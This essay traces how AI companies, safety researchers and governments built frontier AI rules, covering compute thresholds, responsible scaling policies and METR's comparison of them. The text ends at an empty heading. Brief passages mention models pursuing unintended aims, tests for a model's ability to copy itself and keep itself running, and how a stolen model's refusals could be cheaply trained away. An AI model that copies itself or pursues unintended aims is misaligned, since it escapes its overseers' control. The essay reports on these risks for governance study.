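# How AI developers, safety researchers and governments jointly made the rules for frontier AI

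## The people, institutions and events behind frontier AI rules

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The rules for these models, developed since 2023, consist of policies that AI companies published about their own conduct, pledges they made to governments, a European code of practice and laws in a few US states. Most of the rules follow one pattern. A company tests its models for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone make a biological weapon), states in advance which level of ability would call for stronger safeguards, and publishes the plan. Companies wrote the first plans, often with help from researchers who worry about severe harm from AI. Governments then adopted the pattern. Observers disagree about whether that history gives the public reason to trust the rules.

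### Why governments depended on the companies

A model is the trained program that runs underneath a product such as ChatGPT. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, governments and companies defined a "frontier" model as any general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced ones, according to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields. The models that qualify change as more advanced ones are released. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples from March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken both.

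Lawmakers need a firm test, so many of them use the computing power that went into training a model as a proxy for what the model can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this method puts only a light burden on industry, because only a few companies can carry out very large training runs, and only once or twice a year. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which the proxy leaves out.

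Because so few companies build frontier models, governments also lacked knowledge about them. Bengio and colleagues report that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Independent researchers cannot afford to repeat the work to check it. Developers keep private much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that came up during development and the model's results on internal tests. They also have internal models that are more capable than the ones they offer to the public.

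A government could be unaware that a new model existed. Until recently, officials learned of one when the company announced it, or a little earlier if the company chose to tell them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a further problem with models that a company uses only in-house. A regulator needs to know a model's training compute, abilities and uses to show that a law covers it, but cannot demand those facts until it has shown this. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give that access to the UK's AI safety institute, a new government body for testing frontier models, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

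Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, observe that the people who understand the technology best are mostly the ones "building and selling it". This is true of the models but less true of the harm they do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* places much of the expertise for reducing harm, and for doing so legitimately, outside the companies. Someone who runs a welfare office may well know more about how automated decisions go wrong there than the firm that trained the model. Governments relied so heavily on developers partly because they had chosen to regulate models and their dangerous abilities, and the developers had the information about both.

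### Developers, the safety community and states

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) starts from the observation that frontier AI has no single centre of control. The same is true within each of the three groups that made the rules: AI developers, safety researchers and governments.

The most important developers of frontier models here are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, followed by Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia, which makes the chips, recently signed a pledge alongside them. These companies compete hard and differ on safety. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at Seoul, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR.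 There are now twenty signatories. Eight of them have failed to publish the safety framework they promised, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. When six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed to reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

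The safety community is an even looser group of researchers, evaluators, campaigners and funders whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI. Some work for the developers, while others test models from outside, at organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Others write policy papers at institutes funded largely by grants, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI, or campaign for laws or a halt to development. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, describes a diverse group whose worries range from job losses to human extinction, and says many of its members have come to agree that government needs to step in.

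People disagree even about what "safety" means. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares two American texts. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats safety as protection from faulty or discriminatory systems in ordinary use. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 aimed to prevent mass casualties and very large financial damage. Wang traces the second concern to early cybernetics, the post-war study of control in machines and living things, and to transhumanism, a movement for enhancing human beings through technology. According to Wang, the word's vagueness helps groups that disagree work together, because each can give it its own meaning.

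The governments involved are the US federal government, individual US states, the UK and the European Union. The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, and a code that companies may follow to show they comply with it. The UK has mostly convened summits and tested models. In 2023 the Biden administration collected pledges from companies. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented these as a "bridge to government action", and the administration followed them with an executive order. The Trump administration rescinded that order and later issued one against state AI laws, while California and New York passed laws of their own. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that by December 2026 the task force was meeting developers to agree on dates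 for outside audits.

### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven US companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House. | White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first responsible scaling policy, which it developed with METR. | Zhang and colleagues |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI. | Bommasani and colleagues |
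| November 2023 | The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. | Bengio and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. | *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 and asks for an expert report. | Bommasani and colleagues |
| January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110. | Bommasani and colleagues |
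| July 2025 | The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. | Zhang and colleagues |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53. | Zhang and colleagues |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act; President Trump signs an order against state AI laws. | Zhang and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause development if safety measures fall short. | Zhang and colleagues |
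| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. | Basu |
| December 2026 | The six companies agree dates for hiring auditors and setting internal controls. | The Jerusalem Post |

### Three readings of the same events

People agree on the dates but disagree about how to interpret the events as a whole. The interpretation bears on the rules' legitimacy, meaning whether people who had no part in writing them have good reason to accept them.

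One reading, with a fair amount of support, is that experts warned governments of a danger and governments listened. The governments at Bletchley called for an international scientific report, and Bengio and colleagues wrote its second edition with full discretion over the text and guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three senior scholars for advice in September 2024, received the report by Bommasani and colleagues in June 2025, and signed a frontier AI law that September. If this reading is right, the rules have the ordinary legitimacy of expert advice in a democracy, because specialists supplied the knowledge and elected officials made the decisions. That legitimacy depends on the specialists' independence, and would be much weaker if they drew their evidence or salaries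 from the companies.

A harsher reading is that the companies wrote their own rules and governments made them official. The White House stated in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) that Biden's executive order "built on the voluntary commitments" of fifteen companies. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (January 2025) raised the possibility that regulators would adopt the companies' safety policies. About a year later, Zhang and colleagues reported that those policies had informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. California's law requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks.

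Those documents were not very demanding. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria and gave them low marks. They found many commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had kept them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, warn that industry participation can lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry shifts regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. If that happened here, the rules have little legitimacy even where they are sensible, because the companies chose the standard they would be judged by.

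A legislature may copy a company's document because the company lobbied for it or because it was the best draft available, so the fact that the document came first cannot settle whether there was regulatory capture. Some people in the safety community also wanted legislatures to copy these documents. Zhang and colleagues recount that Holden Karnofsky, long a prominent figure in that community, argued that voluntary commitments could serve as prototypes for later regulation. A charge of capture therefore needs evidence about who gained and what the public lost.

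In the third reading, companies, researchers and governments together made both the knowledge about frontier AI and the rules for it, and the knowledge and rules shaped each other. Experts and rule-makers were therefore not separate groups. This idea, called co-production, comes from science and technology studies. One example is the capability threshold, the stated level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. It is a rule, but researchers also use it to decide what to test for. At the Seoul summit, the companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds of their own, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced. The international report that supports the first reading also fits this one. The UK's AI Security Institute helped run its secretariat, people from Apollo Research,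 SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among its industry reviewers.

If the parties did make the knowledge and the rules together, legitimacy depends not only on the experts' sincerity and the companies' restraint but also on who took part, who was missing and to whom the participants are accountable. Wang recalls that Vice President Kamala Harris pressed this point at the Bletchley summit when she asked, of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, "is that not existential for her?" The 2026 international report covers such abuse, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier. They therefore left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had addressed. People who worry mainly about discrimination by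 automated systems will find less about it in the evidence that governments now share about frontier AI.

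## What co-production means and how it can be tested on frontier AI

Co-production is the least familiar of the three readings. Sheila Jasanoff, the Harvard scholar who has done most to develop the idea, uses the term to mean that people work out what the world is like and how they ought to live in it at the same time, and each answer affects the other. This happens whether or not anybody intends it. The name is misleading because in everyday use it means that people with different skills make something together. Jasanoff jokingly calls this everyday sense "Miramax co-production", after the film company, in the Future Earth interview *‘To be inclusive, you need more voices’* (2014).

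In *States of Knowledge*, Jasanoff (2004) contrasts co-production with two simpler accounts. In the first, which underlies the reading of the frontier AI rules as expert advice, scientists find out how things are and lawmakers then decide what to do. In the second, which fits the harsher reading, interests decide everything and knowledge is whatever the powerful find useful. Jasanoff objects that both accounts hold one side fixed and use it to explain the other. Interests also develop over time, since no company could have wanted a high computing threshold before somebody thought of regulating AI by computing power.

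She calls co-production an "idiom", meaning a way of describing and interpreting events, and does not claim that it has the laws or predictive power of a full theory.

### Two strands and four products

Work in this idiom has two strands. The constitutive strand deals with how something new becomes a stable part of the world. Clark Miller's chapter in *States of Knowledge* traces how people came to treat climate as a single global system rather than a collection of local weather patterns. This view gave governments a reason to build global institutions, which in turn relied on it to justify their authority.

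The interactional strand deals with conflicts that arise when people already have settled ideas about what is science and what is politics. The classic case, from historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, is the quarrel between Robert Boyle and Thomas Hobbes in seventeenth-century England. Boyle held that experiments with an air pump, performed before reliable witnesses, could establish facts. Hobbes doubted it. They were arguing about air and about whose word should carry authority in a country that had recently been through political upheaval.

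Jasanoff names four things that people commonly make in this process: identities, institutions, discourses and representations.

Identities are the roles people come to occupy. Through their association, French muscular dystrophy patients turned themselves from subjects of medical research into partners in it. Institutions are bodies that combine knowledge and authority, such as the Imperial Department of Agriculture for the West Indies, which Britain founded in 1898 to address a colonial crisis with crop science. Discourses are ways of talking. When African governments won acceptance for describing the elephant as "manageable" rather than "endangered", they made possible rules that allowed both hunting and protection. Representations are the pictures and figures that stand for things. The political scientist Benedict Anderson gives the example of maps and censuses, which helped the scattered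 people of Indonesia imagine themselves as one nation.

Candidates for all four are easy to find in frontier AI: the professional model evaluator, the AI safety institute, the vocabulary of capability thresholds, and the count of computing operations used as a proxy for a model's power. Showing that rule-making and knowledge-making actually shaped each other is harder.

### Does the law lag behind technology?

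In a popular version of the "science first, law after" account, technology advances quickly and the law falls behind. ASU News' *Professors co-edit book about lag between technology development, oversight* describes a project on this "pacing problem" and quotes the philosopher Peter French, who wrote that ethics and law "have typically lagged far behind technological change". Jasanoff (2007), in *Making Order*, calls this the "law lag" narrative and objects that it treats science and technology as active and law as only reactive.

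In *Law, Science, and Technology*, Jasanoff argues that the law influences invention from the start. It shapes what people understand by proof, ownership, acceptable risk and responsibility, and inventors work within those understandings. Science has also borrowed methods from the law. Boyle's reliance on witnesses, for example, came from the English common-law courts.

The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* (2023) applies the criticism to AI. Governments had been publishing AI strategies since at least 2017, and some offered tax breaks to AI companies. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven AI research institutes, with Google, Amazon and Intel among the partners. At least 26 of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI had ties to large technology companies. According to the essay, politicians who said in 2023 that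 AI had taken them by surprise had spent years encouraging it.

This is good evidence that states promoted AI in general, but weaker evidence that they promoted frontier models, which private investors largely paid for. Some of the lag was also real, since officials did learn of new models from company announcements. Jasanoff seems to accept this. A Times Higher Education review of her book *The Ethics of Invention* reports her as arguing that legal protections usually arrive after a new technology does. The two positions are compatible if we distinguish protective statutes, which may come years late, from the law of contracts, companies and property, which was already in place.

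If the law was already shaping AI development, lawmakers' earlier choices, such as leaving developers free to keep their test results private, help explain why the companies had the best drafts. The view that law always lags behind technology leaves out those choices and makes copying look necessary. On that view, a company's own safety policy may be the only text available, and lawmakers can hardly be blamed for using it.

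### What would count as evidence

Jasanoff writes that co-production calls for illustration more than proof, so a test has to add something to her idiom. The table lists what we would expect to find under each of the three readings.

| Evidence | Companies, researchers and governments made rules and knowledge together | Experts informed governments | Companies supplied the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
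| Direction of influence | Research changes laws, and laws or drafts of laws change what researchers study and how companies test | Findings come first and laws follow them | Company wording passes into law, minus the parts companies dislike |
| Bodies and roles | New bodies and professions appear, and knowledge comes to depend on them | Existing agencies take advice from established experts | Agencies receive company reports that they cannot check |
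| Categories | When a legal definition changes, people begin to count and sort models differently | Definitions change when the science does | Definitions change when companies need them to |

Co-production is too easy to find if the only test is whether officials, companies and researchers talked to each other, since they do that in every technical field. A record of their meetings would show only the round-table kind of co-production. The stronger claim is that the rules and what people know about frontier AI shaped each other, so that each would be different if the other had been. Supporting that claim requires dated documents showing that a law, or the prospect of one, changed the research.

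A new boundary organization, which stands between science and politics and answers to both, would be a sign of co-production only if it changed what each side did, so an office that merely files company reports would not count.

The columns can also overlap. An epistemic community, a network of experts with shared values and policy aims, may advise a government on questions that the government chose. Companies may also capture a regulator that influences them in turn. Evidence of mutual influence therefore counts against a simple one-way transfer, but it does not rule out capture.

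### From a kind of danger to a number

The category "frontier AI" is a good test case for co-production because its history is short and much of it is in public documents. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), a white paper, made the case for regulating frontier AI. It defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks.

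The paper had 24 authors. Eight listed an AI developer or its research arm as an affiliation: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI. A ninth, listed under Harvard, had done the work as a contractor for OpenAI. The first six authors set the paper's direction, and three of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Four authors, including the lead author, belonged to the Centre for the Governance of AI. Others came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. No author listed a government department, a trade union or a consumer group. The paper notes that its authors did not necessarily endorse every claim and that their employers had not endorsed the paper.

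Commenters on drafts included Jack Clark of Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky and Rishi Bommasani. Two years later, Bommasani was the first-named author on California's expert report.

The word "could" in the definition matters because Anderljung and colleagues wanted safeguards to apply before anyone knew which models had such abilities. They thought that the models then on the market did not yet have them, but that the next generation might, and that nobody could reliably predict which models would. A regulator cannot inspect an ability that has not appeared yet, so they suggested looking at models trained with more than some very large amount of computing power as an initial way to identify the ones that mattered. They also warned that better data and algorithms could produce leading models with less computing power, and that their definition was not precise enough for a law.

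The definition deliberately excluded some dangerous systems. The paper describes an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and it proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules. That system would not count as frontier AI because it does only one thing. The paper suggests that more targeted laws would suit such systems better.

#### What the number measures

Computers train a model by doing arithmetic on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for large language models is:

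training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Leading models used about 15 trillion tokens around the start of 2025, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The number is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. It became useful because researchers found "scaling laws" in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. As developers add computing power and data in the right proportions, prediction errors fall at a steady and roughly predictable rate, and practical ability tends to rise. A government can learn the size of a training run in advance, but, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for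 AI* points out, people often discover what a model can do only after training, or even after release.

#### Three laws and two lines

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a second threshold for data centres with a maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A data centre of that capacity would take just under twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full theoretical speed, and longer in practice. Both figures were provisional, and the order required the Secretary of Commerce to develop replacements.

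The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. The EU rules therefore covered the strongest models already in use, while the US order was aimed at their successors.

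California's SB 53 returned to the 10²⁶ threshold, although President Trump had by then rescinded the order that first gave that figure legal force. The California definition counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes.

The meaning of "frontier" changed over time. Anderljung and colleagues used it for models that could be dangerous. At the Seoul summit it meant models that matched the best of the day, and in the statutes it means models trained with at least a certain amount of computation. A small model with a dangerous skill meets the first definition but not the third, while a large, inefficient model may meet the third but not the first.

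#### Why the number became a weaker guide

Caputo explains how newer methods loosened the link between a model's ability and the computing power used to pretrain it. Developers began to build "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Some of the gain in ability comes from further training after pretraining, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts. More of it comes from computing power used while answering.

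The first kind of work is still training, so a law can count the computing power it uses, as California's does. The EU Act refers to the "cumulative" computing power used for training, and Caputo doubts that regulators can interpret the phrase broadly enough to cover the new sources of ability. The computing power a model uses while answering is still not counted, so a model below the threshold can become more capable after a regulator has stopped looking at it.

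Caputo tied this argument to reports that pretraining was "hitting a wall". Pretraining has not stalled, but the argument does not depend on a stall. A fixed number of operations also becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do if developers learn to get more from each one.

#### How the history fits the test

The evidence that research influenced law is partly circumstantial. The white paper came out three months before the executive order, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites it first among the sources for tying scrutiny to computing power. Proving the influence would require drafts of the order or testimony from the people who wrote it.

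There is also a small sign of influence in the other direction, from legislation to research. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues explain that they avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU's AI Act and other legislation already used it. The Act was still a draft at the time. The New Atlantis reports that the original proposal left out general-purpose AI, partly because of lobbying by large technology companies, and that lawmakers were moving to include it by 2023.

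There are also signs of new bodies and altered categories. The US government set up its AI Safety Institute the day after it issued the executive order, to improve the science of testing models. By September 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation* described frontier training runs as those larger than any yet carried out and gave 10²⁶ as the current mark. The order's provisional figure had apparently become part of how a researcher described the technology.

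Some of the evidence supports the harsher reading. The American threshold was too high to cover GPT-4. Anderljung and colleagues had discussed licences for releasing frontier models, and possibly for developing them, but the order relied on reporting and shared test results. That looks like a rule with the parts companies dislike taken out. However, people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had helped write the paper that raised licensing, and a high threshold also follows from its argument that the next generation of models was the one to worry about. The EU's threshold was lower, which is hard to explain if the EU was copying the United States.

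On balance, the threshold looks like a joint product, but one in which a few companies and a small circle of policy researchers had far more say than anyone else. Wang notes that the executive order used "safety" for everything from civil rights to biological security, and takes this breadth as a sign that different communities shaped the text. The computing thresholds, however, addressed only one of those concerns, the large-scale dangers of very large models.

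### Objections to the idiom

A sceptic could accept this history and still ask what the idea of co-production adds. The claim that "each shaped the other" would fit the history of almost any technology, and it does not explain why the order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations rather than 10²⁷.

Jasanoff concedes part of the point. She describes prediction as the hardest case for co-production and says that the approach gives up simplicity for context. It offers answers about how things happened, especially how one way of seeing a problem came to look natural while others dropped out of view. This reply has some force for frontier AI. Someone who assumes that experts simply reported a danger, or that companies simply got their way, has little reason to ask how a count of arithmetic operations came to stand for a threat to public safety. But an account of how this happened doesn't fully explain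 why, which also requires ordinary evidence about drafts, lobbying and votes.

A more serious worry is that the term "co-production" makes unequal parties sound like partners. OpenAI could decide whether to train the next model, but people whose benefits depended on an automated system could not, and they did not help write the definition.

Jasanoff similarly criticizes Bruno Latour, the French sociologist who formally introduced the term, for neglecting who wins, who loses and how burdens fall in his accounts of networks of people and things. Her own work does look at such questions. In the Future Earth interview she recalls how Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, writing in New Delhi in 1991, attacked treating all carbon emissions alike. A molecule from a subsistence farmer's rice paddy counted the same as one from a rich family's third car, so a unit that seemed neutral reproduced an existing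 inequality. Measuring AI models by their training operations is open to the same suspicion. The unit is convenient for someone worried about the largest models but useless to someone whose welfare claim has been refused by a small one.

She and two colleagues argued this point about scientists who regulate themselves in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. They concentrated on the danger they knew best, the escape of an organism from a laboratory, and devised levels of containment to prevent it. They kept biosecurity and ethics off the agenda and did not consider the deliberate release of modified crops, which later caused bitter disputes around the world. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were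 making public policy. And they were making it in private."

The idiom of co-production can expose unequal power, but it doesn't require its users to look for it. Anyone who applies it to frontier AI therefore has to ask separately who could have refused a rule and who was absent from the discussions that produced it.

The last objection is that co-production is no test of legitimacy. If people always make knowledge and social order together, they do so in good regimes and bad ones, so finding that it happened with frontier AI is neither praise nor blame. Jasanoff replies that the approach helps critics recover the alternatives that were open before a choice became fixed. This is useful because a number in a statute soon looks like a technical fact, but it doesn't establish which alternative people should have chosen.

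When Jasanoff does pass judgement, she draws on ideas about democracy. Issues in Science and Technology calls for a wide range of people to help set the agenda at the start, and for repeated chances, as experience accumulates, to reconsider how a problem was first framed. The computing threshold does poorly on the first requirement and somewhat better on the second, at least in Europe, where the Commission must keep the criteria in line with the technology. But the Commission could change the threshold every year without asking whether computing power was the right thing to measure.

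## How developers and evaluators wrote the first scaling policies

Governments can use a computing threshold to decide which models to watch, but the threshold doesn't specify what a developer should do when one of them turns out to be dangerous. In 2023 a small group of evaluators and one company developed the responsible scaling policy to fill this gap. The core of the policy is a developer's promise to have specified protections in place if a model gains a specified dangerous ability, and to stop until those protections are ready.

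### From ARC Evals to three companies

The evaluators worked at ARC Evals, a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that soon became independent as METR. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the group credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the idea's content and design, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. At the time, Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. In *We're Not Ready*, he wrote that he had spent much of the previous few months helping to get such policies adopted. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

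Anthropic's policy, the first of its kind, took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post appeared. Anthropic (2023) wrote that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. It also consulted ARC Evals on its tests for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running.

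Governments had some influence from the start. Anthropic named policy proposals in the UK, the EU and the US as a second inspiration, and it loosely modelled its "AI safety levels" on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. METR's post cites a California state senator's press release and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, as other discussions of responsible scaling. In October 2023, within weeks of Anthropic's policy, Donelan's department published a list of best practices for "responsible capability scaling". *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, later checked Anthropic's policy against that list. The co-production reading would predict that a company would draw on government proposals and a government would then issue guidance on the same practice, but this sequence doesn't show how much of the guidance came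 from Anthropic's text.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came after Anthropic's policy and before the Seoul summit of May 2024. Anthropic (2026) counts both as successes of its policy. The timing is consistent with that claim, but Anthropic is not a neutral source.

The three frameworks have much the same structure but use different terms. In the versions quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, OpenAI sets two thresholds for each kind of risk. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", which cover misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

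### A biological-weapons threshold, step by step

Anthropic's first policy shows how the parts of a framework fit together. Its threshold for biological weapons is the most useful example because the company later had to act on it.

A framework begins with a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI model could lead to disaster. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI model had to cause it directly, and it had to be something that would not have happened without the model. For biological threats, METR feared that a model could guide would-be terrorists through laboratory protocols that now require expertise.

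Under Anthropic's capability threshold, a model reached AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with using search engines and textbooks. Anthropic made this threshold stricter by leaving other companies' language models out of the comparison, so it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. It also judged a model by what it could do after further work costing less than 1% of the original training bill, because someone who stole the model could cheaply train away its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

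Anthropic promised to test for early signs of ASL-3 abilities every three months and each time a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvements in method. The company aimed to leave a sixfold buffer between the effective compute at which a test would trigger and the level at which the danger began. If a model fell just short of the trigger at an effective compute of T, it could reach 4T by the next test. The danger would begin at 6T, so the company would still have a margin of 6T ÷ 4T, or 1.5, in which to stop.

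That calculation requires knowing where 6T lies. In its notes on past revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence.

The safeguards came in two sets. Anthropic had to have containment measures in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, and deployment measures in place before anyone used the model, even inside the company. The containment measures were meant to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal the weights (the trained model's parameters), and expensive for a state to do so. The deployment measures included a test that the model passed only if leading experts tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours per subject.

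The decision to continue or halt depended on the first two results. If a test triggered and the containment measures were ready, training could go on. If they were not ready, Anthropic would pause and check whether the test had been too sensitive. If it had, the company would improve the test. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the protections existed, and if the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock access to the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford to pause.

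A "responsible scaling officer" reported every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees helped choose the board. The board could revise the policy after consulting the trust, but Anthropic had to publish the change before acting on it. Nobody outside this structure could order a halt or block a revision.

#### What happened when the threshold came close

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having established that any model had crossed the capability threshold for them. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but those tests are too easy to establish whether the risk is high. Anthropic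 therefore supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that developers release stronger models before the results are in.

The threshold clearly shaped research, since it gave Anthropic a reason to run the trial and find out how much a model helps a novice with lab work. The policy also led the company to add classifiers to its product, which are programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Karnofsky, who worked on the policy inside Anthropic, believes that without something like it, the company's models would be easier to trick into giving dangerous help. He is judging his own work, but he gives specifics: many departments had to cooperate, and a publicly declared goal got busy people to do so.

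Anthropic had also loosened two requirements shortly before. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that mass misuse was more likely to come from users breaking the safeguards than from an employee stealing the weights. That argument is reasonable, but the company relaxed the standard in the same month it had to meet it.

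### How a comparison can become a standard

In August 2024 METR published its first comparison of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks. It updated the document as more companies wrote policies, and by December 2025 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered twelve companies. The additions were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR looked for nine elements in each policy.

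| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on release and use | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

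All twelve companies described safeguards and some form of oversight. Fewer committed to testing a model hard enough to find its full abilities. Halting development was the part of the original idea that could cost a company the most, and a third of the policies set no conditions for it.

The biological thresholds are very similar. Anthropic worries about people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI refers to novices with a basic relevant technical background, Microsoft to people with a STEM education, and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, to someone with only introductory biology. Several companies made nearly the same judgement about which people to worry about, though no experiment showed that this was the right threshold. The baselines differ more. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so its baseline stays fixed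 as other AI models improve.

METR presents its document as a description, but it can also work as a guide. METR (2024) wrote that the excerpts from the first three frameworks "expand on the high-level objectives" of the Seoul commitments. Most of the Seoul signatories had yet to publish a detailed policy, and METR's document gave them a list of parts with sample wording for each. Listing capability thresholds as a "common element" also makes a policy without them look incomplete, even though three of the twelve policies lack them.

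The December 2025 edition also prints passages from the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 beside the companies' own text. The passages on thresholds are so similar to the companies' that a reader could easily take the code and the law for later versions of the policies. The code calls for measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do, and SB 53 calls for developers to describe the thresholds they use.

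METR had proposed this kind of policy, advised on the first one and then defined the terms for comparing the rest. Few organisations were better placed to influence what counted as normal, and METR needed no formal authority to do so. None of this proves that a company or a legislator worked from its list.

### The 2023 argument over conditional promises

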